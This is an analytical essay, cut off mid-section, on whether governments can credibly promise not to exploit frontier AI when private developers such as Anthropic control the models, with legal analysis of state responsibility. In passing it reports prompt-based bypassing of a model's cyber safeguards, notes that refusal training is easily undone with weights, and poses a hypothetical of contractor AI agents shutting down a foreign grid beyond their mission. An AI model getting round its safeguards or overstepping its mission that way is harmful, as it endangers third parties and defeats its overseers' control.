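# Private AI developers and the security assurances governments give

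## What a security assurance is and how a private developer complicates it

A security assurance is a promise that one state makes about the security of another. In the best-known ones, states with nuclear weapons promise not to use them against states that have agreed not to acquire them. A government that leads in artificial intelligence could similarly promise not to attack or coerce other countries with its most advanced AI, perhaps in return for their agreeing not to build frontier systems, which are models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently make.

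In the United States, though, private companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the frontier models and decide, within the law, who may use them. So a promise of this kind involves a promising state, which makes it; a forgoing state, which receives it and gives up frontier development; and a developer, which trains the models and may not have promised anything.

### Negative and positive assurances

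A negative assurance is a promise not to attack, threaten or coerce, while a positive assurance is a promise of help or access. Nuclear-armed states have given both kinds to the states that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as non-nuclear members. Ukraine's case shows how such assurances are worded.

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory (Polskie Radio, 2025). The deal that removed it was the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed with Ukraine in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Most of its six short points are negative. The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion, and not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state.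 The positive commitments are limited. If someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, the three powers would seek immediate action from the UN Security Council, where each holds a veto. The signatories also agreed to consult if a question arose about any of these commitments.

According to Euromaidan Press (2014), Ukraine had asked for guarantees, which would have amounted to an alliance, but none of the powers was willing to go that far. The wording obscured the difference. The English title uses "assurances", the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three texts are equally valid. Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* records that Kazakhstan and Belarus received the same assurances in separate memoranda. The US and Russia reaffirmed the assurances to Ukraine in 2009, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched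 a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Ukraine agreed to remove all nuclear weapons from its territory within a fixed period, while the promises it got in return had no end date or penalty for breach and depended on future governments to keep them.

A state that gave up frontier AI would be in a similar position. While it develops its own systems, it may catch up or at least have something to bargain with. Once it stops, it depends on how the remaining developers behave. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the extreme case, a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals at the mercy of one state. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage an AI project heading towards such a monopoly, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centres. A believable assurance would give a worried state some reason not to race or sabotage.

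### Decisive strategic advantage

How much a state should worry depends partly on whether AI can deliver that sort of dominance. The usual term is decisive strategic advantage, which means the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes this definition from forthcoming work by Coates. Much of the theory below comes from that paper, which is the fullest treatment so far of how the US might promise not to exploit such an advantage.

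Those who expect the advantage tend to expect it quickly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman, who criticise racing, argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the leap in military capability would have to be very fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up or interfere. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones.

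The second condition attracts most of the doubt. Patell and Guest report that Coates thinks a decisive advantage unlikely on technical grounds, and they cite Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, the pair explained that to dominate a nuclear-armed rival, a state must remove that rival's ability to strike back. It could try to destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. Submarines make the first option hard. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one is enough to ruin the plan. The rival can also jam sensors and deploy decoys. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita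 Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, even a first strike that was 95% effective would leave the attacker facing unacceptable damage.

The political scientist James Fearon reaches the same view in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He adds that nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so no leader could trust an estimate of its chances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is that a rival able to steal the front-runner's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) may never fall far behind.

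Pimpale (2026) disagrees, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI capabilities could let one nuclear power disarm another. Lalwani herself grants that a very fast takeoff in AI capability could change her conclusion.

The sceptics seem to have the stronger case for now, at least where both sides have well-protected nuclear forces. But most states have no nuclear weapons, so they can take little comfort from this argument. Whoever leads in AI would not need to find a single submarine to dominate such a state. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lesser advantage "subnuclear dominance", and one of their examples is a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. So a non-nuclear state might want an assurance even if every doubt about decisive advantage is correct. A nuclear-armed state might want one too, if its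 leaders believe a decisive advantage is possible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that what leaders expect of the technology matters more for stability than what it can really do.

### Why such a promise is hard to believe

A commitment is credible when its recipient has reason to believe that the other side will keep it when the time comes. Game theorists put this more strictly: keeping the promise must be in the promiser's interest at that later moment. Write G for what the promising state would gain by breaking its word and C for what breaking it would cost. The promise is credible if C > G. (In the formal model that Patell and Guest build, a tie is enough.)

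Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state promises not to coerce its neighbour at a time when coercion would bring it gains worth 20 and losses worth 30 from reduced trade and angry allies. It keeps its word. Some years later, the state has far more capable AI and could easily subdue the neighbour. The gains from coercion have risen to 200 while the losses are still 30, so breaking the same promise would now bring a net gain of 170.

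This is the **power-shift problem**. The standard source is Robert Powell's 2006 article on war as a commitment problem. Patell and Guest draw on it to argue that bargaining can collapse into conflict even when both sides know everything about each other. The forgoing state can foresee that the promising state may break its word once it is more powerful, even if the promise is sincere today.

AI may also lower C, what a state loses by breaking its promise. States usually hold one another to their promises through repeated dealings, which works only if the injured state and its friends still have some leverage. A state with a decisive advantage might no longer care about sanctions. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. They don't think C falls to zero, since ruling as a tyrant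 has drawbacks compared with simply outgrowing everyone else, but they think it is probably too small by itself to make a state keep its promise.

The **type-shift problem** is that a government's intentions can change. Signalling models usually give each state a fixed "type", here either restrained (it gains nothing from domination) or aggressive (it would like to dominate). But elections bring in new leaders, and the old ones may change their minds as dominance comes within reach. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note that the US did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, and they take this as a sign that norms and politics restrain even the very powerful. That is evidence of restraint, but it concerns the leaders of the 1940s.

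Patell and Guest calculate how high the risk of betrayal can be before a promise of restraint no longer prevents war. Let p be the chance that a state now restrained turns aggressive once it has the advantage. Let V be the other side's loss if it is dominated, and c its loss from a preventive war fought now to stop the AI project. Trusting the promise has an expected loss of pV, so the other side refrains from war only if p ≤ c/V. If it would lose 100 from domination and 40 from war, it can tolerate up to a 40% chance of betrayal.

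A state deciding whether to give up its own AI programme faces a stricter version of this test, because it can keep building, which is less harmful to it than war. Suppose that continuing the race would keep it safe but involve a loss of 10, counting both money and danger. It should then stop only if it puts the chance of betrayal at 10% or less. An assurance good enough to prevent a war may therefore be far too weak to persuade a state to give up its programme.

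#### Costs that prove something and costs that do not

A promiser can try to back its words with a costly signal, an action burdensome enough to convey information or to change the promiser's later incentives. In 1997, Fearon distinguished two kinds of signal, tying one's hands and sinking costs. Patell and Guest use a longer list from Kai Quek (2021) and ask how well each kind works when a decisive advantage is at stake.

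| Kind of cost | When the state bears it | Example | Effect on a later decision to break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Loss of reputation after a public pledge | Deters, if the cost exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | None |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | None |
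| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds in escrow | Deters, if the cost exceeds the gain |

Sunk costs do badly here because an aggressive state has more reason to pay them than a restrained one, though in other settings a large up-front payment is a sign of sincerity. Take the numbers above, and suppose that without the payment the other side starts a war that leaves each of them 40 worse off. A restrained state will pay up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will pay up to 240, because it avoids the war and later gains 200 from domination. A restrained state would refuse any payment that an aggressive state would refuse, so the forgoing state can't tell from a payment which kind of government it is dealing with.

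In the basic model, tying hands doesn't reveal a state's type either, but it can make the type irrelevant. If the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds 200, even the aggressive state keeps it. Patell and Guest find one exception in which the signal does distinguish the two types, though it is a narrow basis for a treaty. The penalty must be very large, and the aggressive state must fear leaving its advantage unused, and perhaps losing it to a rival, at least as much as it fears war.

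All of this assumes the worst case, in which everyone knows the decisive advantage is coming. Patell and Guest think a realistic adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the US will get it, and whether the US would use it to destroy other states' independence. Suppose a forgoing state puts these at 50%, 50% and 60%, each given the one before. Its overall risk is then 15%, so it would not start a war (its limit was 40%) but would keep building (its limit was 10%). An assurance that merely halved the last figure, from 60% to 30%, would lower the overall risk to 7.5%, and stopping would then make sense. Even this weak assurance would be enough because the state already doubts that the advantage is possible and that the US will get it, which seems to me the strongest case for attempting one.

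### What governments have promised about AI so far

No government appears to have promised not to use advanced AI against another state in return for that state staying out of frontier development. Patell and Guest (February 2026) treat such an assurance as something the US could give, and none of the other works discussed above mentions a state that has given one. An assurance given privately or very recently might not appear in them.

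The closest existing parallels concern nuclear launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that several nations have given assurances that they will not hand the launch decision to AI, but gives reasons to doubt that every nuclear power would stick to this. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might find automation attractive. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that the US has not rescinded its Biden-era Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI but seems to pay it little attention. It also reports that the powers now building AI into their nuclear forces have not agreed on what meaningful human control would mean in practice.

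In these pledges, a state says how it will run its own forces. It doesn't promise safety to any particular country, and nobody gave anything up to get the pledges.

Older and broader promises arguably cover AI already. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force makes no exception for new technology. In Budapest the three powers promised never to use any of "their weapons" against Ukraine except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the Charter, and an AI-guided US military weapon would surely count. The word "their" is harder to apply to a model that a company owns.

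### Three parties instead of two

The theory of commitment normally assumes a single party that makes the promise and controls the weapons. Each signatory at Budapest was such a party, since it commanded its own nuclear forces. With frontier AI, a government can make the promise while a private developer controls the system, and the developer's C and G can differ from the government's. Suppose a treaty raises the government's loss from breach (C) to 250, against a gain (G) of 200. The government will keep its word. But if the developer could earn 20 by selling a foreign client the means to coerce the forgoing state, and expects to lose only 5 by doing so, the government's good faith does not protect that state.

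The separation could also make the promise harder to break. If the government needed the developer's cooperation to break it, a developer that stood to lose heavily as a result might refuse.

Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington can control advanced AI built by an American lab, and he describes the US private sector as powerful and only loosely subject to government influence. Patell and Guest think the distinction between the public and private sectors matters less than it might seem, partly because the government can buy what the companies make.

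Whether they are right depends on three questions. Can a state, in law and in practice, promise restraint over systems that a developer controls? Could the developer break that promise, or hold its own government to it? Should the developer also make a promise of its own to the forgoing state?

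## What it means for a company to hold a decisive capability

An army that buys a missile stores it and decides when to fire it, while the manufacturer keeps only the ability to make more. Control of a frontier AI model can be harder to divide clearly, because one company can train the model, another can own the computers that run it, and a government can use it every day without controlling either. At least seven powers over a model bear on a security assurance.

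| Power | What it allows | Who has it in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Copying the model and running it without asking anyone | Developers, with copies on the cloud services that run their models |
| Computing power | Running the model and training the next one | A small number of cloud companies, some of them also developers |
| Staff and know-how | Building a better model | Developers |
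| Control of access | Deciding who may use the model, and for what | Developers, subject to government objections and export orders |
| Control of behaviour | Training the model to refuse some requests | Developers, imperfectly |
| The decision to release | Selling the model or keeping it back | Developers |
| Knowledge of unreleased models | Seeing a capability before outsiders do | Developers, and officials when a developer tells them |

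### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic used most of these powers at once in handling Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same list of flaws to break into systems that defenders would use to repair them.

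The launch may have exaggerated Mythos Preview's lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a breakthrough. Anthropic itself predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. So states badly wanted the model, but it was not a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition has to last.

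Anthropic alone decided to hold the model back. The company writes in its *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, that even its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it to do so. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that no regulator had the authority to demand such caution and that no government could have stopped a wide release. The second claim now looks too strong, because in June a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two successor models from all customers, though the order came after their release.

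Anthropic also chose who would get Mythos Preview. It began with eleven launch partners (a bank, a software foundation and nine technology companies) and added more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. It did not publish the list of added organisations. *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported, citing a source, that one of them was the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. A foreign government reading the announcement would not have seen any intelligence agency named.

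Other governments, and other parts of the American government, had to ask a company for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes talks between the White House and Anthropic over the terms on which federal agencies might use the model, while the Pentagon was trying to blacklist the company. The NSA's British counterparts got access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that by mid-May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access, although OpenAI was already sharing its own cyber model with the EU. Senior Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to ask in person.

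At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the company's AI model, and they refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a New York Times report.

The US government had some influence over who received access. In late April an administration official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The official cited the risk of misuse and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without degrading service for existing federal users. Quartz (2026) reports that Washington blocked at least some of Anthropic's attempts to widen the programme, and that the company regarded American clearance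 as a precondition for giving foreign governments access. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200, well above the 120 the White House had opposed in April.

The export order came ten days later. The government has since lifted it, and Anthropic again vets the organisations that may use the current version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In practice, the company draws up the access list, and the government can object to it or suspend it. Neither fully controls access. On the day of the April announcement, a small group of unauthorised users reached the model. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) traces their access to a third-party contractor.

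### Weights, computing power and know-how

The organisations on the list can use the model without its weights by sending requests to a copy that runs on Anthropic's own service or on the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic keeps most customers' Mythos data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, so it can see much of what its customers do and cut them off.

It is unclear whether this applies to the NSA, because Axios could not establish how the agency uses the model. The answer matters because Anthropic could stop an agency that sends it requests, but would have no technical means of stopping one that ran the model's weights on its own computers.

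Fewer companies control computing power than control the models. A few firms make the specialised chips, and developers get most of them through a small number of cloud providers, which is why Just Security recommends that governments regulate at this point in the supply chain. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that, as of May 2025, the US had about 75% of the world's capacity in large clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. Google makes its own chips and runs its own cloud, so it has both the model weights and the machines to run them. Anthropic depends on other companies for much of its computing capacity.

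Developers hold almost all of the know-how, and the gap in spending may explain why. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024, a ratio of about 33 to 1. The comparison is rough because it leaves out defence research and because private investment pays for much besides research. But adding the known military contracts would hardly change it. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which had a ceiling of $200 million, come to less than 1% of the private total. A government can hire experts and buy chips, but at these levels of spending it is a customer for frontier models and would need years or an enormous budget to build them itself.

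### Behaviour and unreleased models

After a model has learned from its initial data, the developer trains it further to behave in particular ways. Anthropic trains its models towards a constitution, a document that sets out the values it wants them to have. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, for testing. A developer can release the same model with different restrictions. Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations may use, and Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in areas such as cyberattacks and biology.

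A developer decides what its model is meant to refuse, but it can't guarantee that the model will refuse. In June, Amazon's researchers used a series of prompts to get an earlier Fable model to reveal information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

The power governments most obviously lack is knowledge of unreleased models. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. The company voluntarily briefed the Commerce Department, the federal cybersecurity agency and other senior officials before the announcement. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar arrangements in May, agreeing to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as the Washington Examiner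 reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes the order's statement that the programme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. In September the administration was still keeping the framework for these reviews confidential, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. A state that forgoes such a capability therefore cannot tell how much Washington knows about the models its promises would cover. Because the access is tied to release, a developer that keeps a model for its own use has no occasion to offer the government access.

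### Who owns and runs China's developers

China's best-known developers are companies too. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Moonshot is a start-up whose private investors include Alibaba. Founders and managers run these firms day to day, so on paper the arrangement resembles the American one, but there is a larger political difference. Segal grants that the firms' interests and the state's don't always coincide, but sees "little question" that the Communist Party is in command, setting long-term strategy and steering private effort towards it. The Pentagon evidently also sees close ties, since it has put Alibaba on a blacklist of companies linked to the Chinese military.

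The Chinese firms also have less control over the models they make. Many publish their weights, and a developer that does so can never withdraw the model or decide who uses it. It keeps only the know-how to build the next one. The firms' computing power increasingly comes from Chinese suppliers, whose share of the country's AI chip market rose from under 10% before the American export controls of 2022 to nearly 50% three years later, according to a Harvard Kennedy School analysis.

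### Does private ownership matter?

Patell and Guest accept that companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI in the US. They still aim most of their proposals at the government, and they give three reasons for doing so.

They argue that the government can buy strategically important capabilities from companies that remain independent. It already buys most of its weapons from contractors. The comparison with weapons is imperfect, because a contractor hands the weapon over, while a developer usually sells the use of its model on its own terms and can stop selling. But the basic argument is sound for a forgoing state that fears Washington, because a government that buys a dangerous capability is about as threatening as one that builds it.

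The weakness in Patell and Guest's argument is its assumption that parts of the government, such as the military, would carry out any attack on another state's survival. If so, binding the government would be enough, whoever owned the model. But Segal warns that a lab with superintelligence could itself launch cyberattacks or devise new weapons to seize power.

While companies have no armies and their own governments can arrest their managers, it seems reasonable to assume that no company will conquer a country. It is much less safe to assume that none will cause the "subnuclear" harms that a non-nuclear state has most reason to fear. A crippling cyberattack on a small country, for example, needs neither an army nor much time.

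Patell and Guest also expect that the government and the developers may become more closely tied. Events in 2026 partly support this. Officials now test several developers' models before release, the NSA uses Mythos, and the White House has bargained over Anthropic's customer list. Yet in the same months, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, were in court against each other. Close ties evidently don't produce a single chain of command on either side. Patell and Guest are also making a forecast, and a forgoing state offered a promise today has to judge it by current conditions.

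Even if a company's ties to its government are loose, adversaries may believe that they are close. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied how the Chinese military responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used synthetic control, a statistical technique that combines other cases to estimate what would have happened without the event. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo's release in 2016. The texts also showed that Chinese military researchers had treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power, even though DeepMind was a London laboratory whose link to the United States was its American parent company.

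Xiao's finding supports a narrower claim than the one Patell and Guest need. It concerns how states judge a rival country's capabilities, and a state can think that Google's abilities add to American power without thinking that Google takes orders. Chinese behaviour in 2026 suggests that Beijing does see the difference. The think tank in Singapore took its request to Anthropic, not to the US government. In August a social media account that often signals official Chinese thinking demanded proof, before any substantive talks, that American AI companies were subject to safety, disclosure and audit rules. It also complained of an order "partly defined by American companies". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported the post and also found that Chinese officials were worried that Mythos could be used against their country. The post was partly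 a bargaining move, but whoever wrote it plainly thought that Washington's control over the companies was open to question.

If a forgoing state wrongly believes that American developers are arms of the government, it will accept Washington's promise more readily, because it will assume that the promise covers them. But if a developer then acts on its own, the state will take this for a deliberate betrayal by Washington and may respond against the US itself.

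Patell and Guest are largely right that a state worried about American AI should worry about the American government, whoever owns the model. They are less convincing on whether the government can make promises on the developers' behalf, because being able to buy a capability doesn't mean it can stop the owner from using it.

### Holding only some of the powers

These powers rarely all sit in one place, and an assurance means different things depending on which of them are missing.

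A firm that has a model's weights but no computers can deny the model to everyone else, but it needs a supplier's help to use it. Anthropic is close enough to this position to show the consequences. In April the White House cited the company's shortage of computing power as a reason not to add customers. In June, Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with cloud services, raised concerns about Fable with senior officials, and the export order followed the next day. Fortune could not establish whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Either way, a cloud provider can learn things about a developer's model and pass them on, and it could presumably refuse to run the model. A forgoing state would want to know what both the developer and its cloud provider had promised.

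A government might have a copy of the weights and the computers to run it, but be unable to update the model. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests, so the developer's safeguards would not stop the government. For a while, the government would have everything it needed to attack. But its copy would quickly become outdated. Anthropic released three successors to Mythos Preview by November, and the score on one cybersecurity benchmark rose from 78.3% to 89.6% between the last two alone. Defenders would also be repairing the flaws that the old model could find.

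A government that has a copy of a developer's model could break a negative assurance or keep one, at least for its own copy. It could not honestly give a positive assurance of lasting access to the best models, because it would depend on the developer for every new one. The copy would not give the government a decisive strategic advantage unless it used the copy early to stop everyone else from catching up.

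The hardest case for a state giving an assurance is a firm with an unreleased model that the government does not know about. If the firm also owns its computers, it has every power in the table and the government has none. A promise that American AI will not harm the forgoing state would nominally cover this model, but no official could enforce it. Patell and Guest discuss a version of this problem in which foreign adversaries need to be sure that no highly capable systems exist beyond those they know of. They think verifying this might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the US to rule out secret data centres. The US government would need much the same information about its own companies to know what it was promising.

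## Whether a state is legally answerable for what its AI companies do

Suppose a developer harms a state that has given up frontier AI in return for a promise of safety. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set two conditions for holding the state that made the promise responsible. The harmful conduct, which can be a failure to act, must be attributable to that state and breach one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, has accepted the two articles that matter most for companies as customary law, which binds every state.

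Attribution is the legal step by which a person's or company's act counts as an act of the state. By default, international law does not attribute the acts of citizens and companies to their state, partly because they often act for themselves and partly because state responsibility is meant to cover what the state does as an organisation. So if Google or OpenAI attacked a foreign network on its own initiative, that alone would not make it an attack by the United States.

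### When a company's act becomes the state's

Article 4 covers the organs of a state, such as its ministries, courts, armed forces and intelligence agencies. The state answers for them even when they exceed their orders. If the NSA used a developer's model to attack a foreign power station, the attack would be an act of the United States, whoever had trained the model and even if the model had picked the target. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that the law settles this case easily, and that autonomy mainly complicates the separate question of which individual is responsible.

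A private developer is not an organ of the state. The ICJ treats a body without that formal status as one only if it depends completely on the state and is merely the state's instrument. A company that takes the Pentagon to court clearly does not meet that test.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have some governmental authority under domestic law. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. Selling a model to the army gives a developer no governmental authority, so article 5 does not apply. If Congress empowered the developer to disable foreign hackers' servers on the government's behalf, article 5 would cover that work, even if the developer chose each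 server itself.

Under article 8, a company's harmful act counts as the state's if the company carried out that particular act on the state's instructions, under its direction or under its control. Owning the company isn't enough. The International Law Commission cites a case in which a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property. The seizure did not count as Iran's act because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct it. By the same reasoning, the Communist Party's influence over the long-term strategy of Chinese developers would not by itself make an attack by Alibaba an attack by China.

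Article 8 also leaves room for dispute when a contractor exceeds its instructions. A government that gives lawful instructions to a private company does not generally take on the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose the Pentagon hires a developer to map weak points in the networks of the Pentagon's suppliers, and the developer's AI agents follow a connection into a foreign grid and shut it down. Under the commentary, a tribunal would ask whether the shutdown was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The US would have a good argument that the shutdown clearly went beyond the mission.

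Finally, under article 11 a state can make a private act its own by adopting it afterwards. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ treated the occupation as an act of Iran from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it. Praise alone is usually not enough. A president who merely welcomed a blackout caused by an American developer would probably not have adopted it, but one who kept it going to extract concessions would have.

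### How much control is enough

The ICJ first set out what "control" means in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over US support for the contras, a rebel force. The Court held the US responsible for its own part in planning, directing and supporting the contras' operations. It would have been responsible for the contras' crimes only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them, and heavy subsidies did not amount to such control, even though the contras depended on them.

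In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It asked whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state not only paid for and equipped the group but also helped plan and supervise its military operations. The state did not have to direct each operation.

The ICJ (2007) rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility when Bosnia sued Serbia over genocide. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men after taking Srebrenica. The Court found that this was genocide but did not attribute it to Belgrade, because Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade gave instructions for the killings or controlled the operation. The judges wrote that overall control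 would stretch the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". They also pointed out that the Yugoslavia tribunal tried individuals and did not need to rule on state responsibility. A dissenting judge preferred overall control for crimes that the state and the group both intend (ICJ, 2007), but effective control remains the Court's test.

The US government's known dealings with developers would not meet either the overall control test or the effective control test. Officials evaluate models before release, buy access and object to certain customers, none of which amounts to planning an attack. The choice of test would matter if a government and a developer planned a cyber campaign together and the developer then hit a target the government had not discussed. That attack would probably count as the state's under the overall control test, but as the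 company's alone under the effective control test.

Durkee (2024) thinks the Commission's rules cover too little and are beginning to look outdated as governments outsource public functions to companies. When a government hires a contractor to guard its prisons, it hands over a power it once held, and article 5 can make the state responsible for how the contractor uses that power. Frontier AI may fit the rules even less well, because the US government never had a frontier model to hand over.

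State responsibility would also be hard to prove. The ICJ requires fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges, and evidence that a government had instructed a developer would probably be in classified files or the developer's own logs. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes making three findings: whose system carried out the operation, who configured and activated it, and who commanded its deployment. Proving one would not prove the others. This approach would help to trace an operation by a military unit. If a developer had acted alone, the evidence would implicate only the company, and the forgoing state would have no claim against the government under article 8.

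### The duty to prevent harm

A state can be responsible for failing to stop a company even when the company's act is not legally attributed to the state. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent activity on its territory from seriously harming other states. If a private mob seizes an embassy, for example, the seizure alone does not make the host government responsible, but a failure to protect the building does.

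The leading case is the ICJ's *Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania had no navy, and Britain could not prove its theory that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. The Court held Albania responsible anyway, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

The difficult part was proving that Albania knew about the mines. The ICJ said that control of the territory did not in itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But a foreign victim can rarely investigate inside another state, so the Court let Britain rely on inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had been watching the channel closely. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have passed within about 500 metres of the shore. When the Court's experts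 sent a blacked-out ship along the coast on a moonless night, observers at a lookout post clearly saw and heard it. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines. On the day of the explosions, Albania had almost two hours to warn the approaching ships but did nothing.

Officials can see much less of an AI operation inside a company's data centre. In the US they may not even know that a model exists until its developer offers it for release. A government that never asks about unreleased models may therefore be harder to hold responsible than one that inspects them, which creates a perverse incentive not to ask. Case law limits this incentive a little. A state can't answer a request for an explanation just by pleading ignorance. In 2007 the ICJ also found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, although nobody had shown that it knew of the plan to kill the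 men of Srebrenica. It was enough that Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide and had the means to try to prevent it.

That duty came from the Genocide Convention. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that it was a duty of conduct, meaning that Serbia had to use the means reasonably available to it to prevent the massacre but did not have to succeed. The Court declared that Serbia had broken this obligation but awarded Bosnia no compensation for the breach, because it could not be sufficiently certain that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried.

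*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life gives states a positive duty to take precautions against dangerous AI, whether public bodies or private enterprises control its design. This argument is more useful to a country's own residents than to a forgoing state, because human rights treaties chiefly protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and the US has long read its main treaty obligations that way.

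The US also disputes the general duty in cyberspace, where it would matter most. In 2021 it told other governments at the UN that it had not found enough state practice to make due diligence a general legal obligation there. Other governments disagree, but a forgoing state that relied on this duty against the US would have to win that argument before it could turn to the facts. The state would avoid that dispute, and so do better, by putting the duty into the assurance itself.

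### Three wordings and one power grid

A government could promise "we will not use AI against you", "we will not acquire or direct such use", or "we will ensure that no one under our jurisdiction does so". It would break all three promises if it ordered an attack. The promises differ when a developer, without any request from an official, runs an AI operation that disables the forgoing state's power grid.

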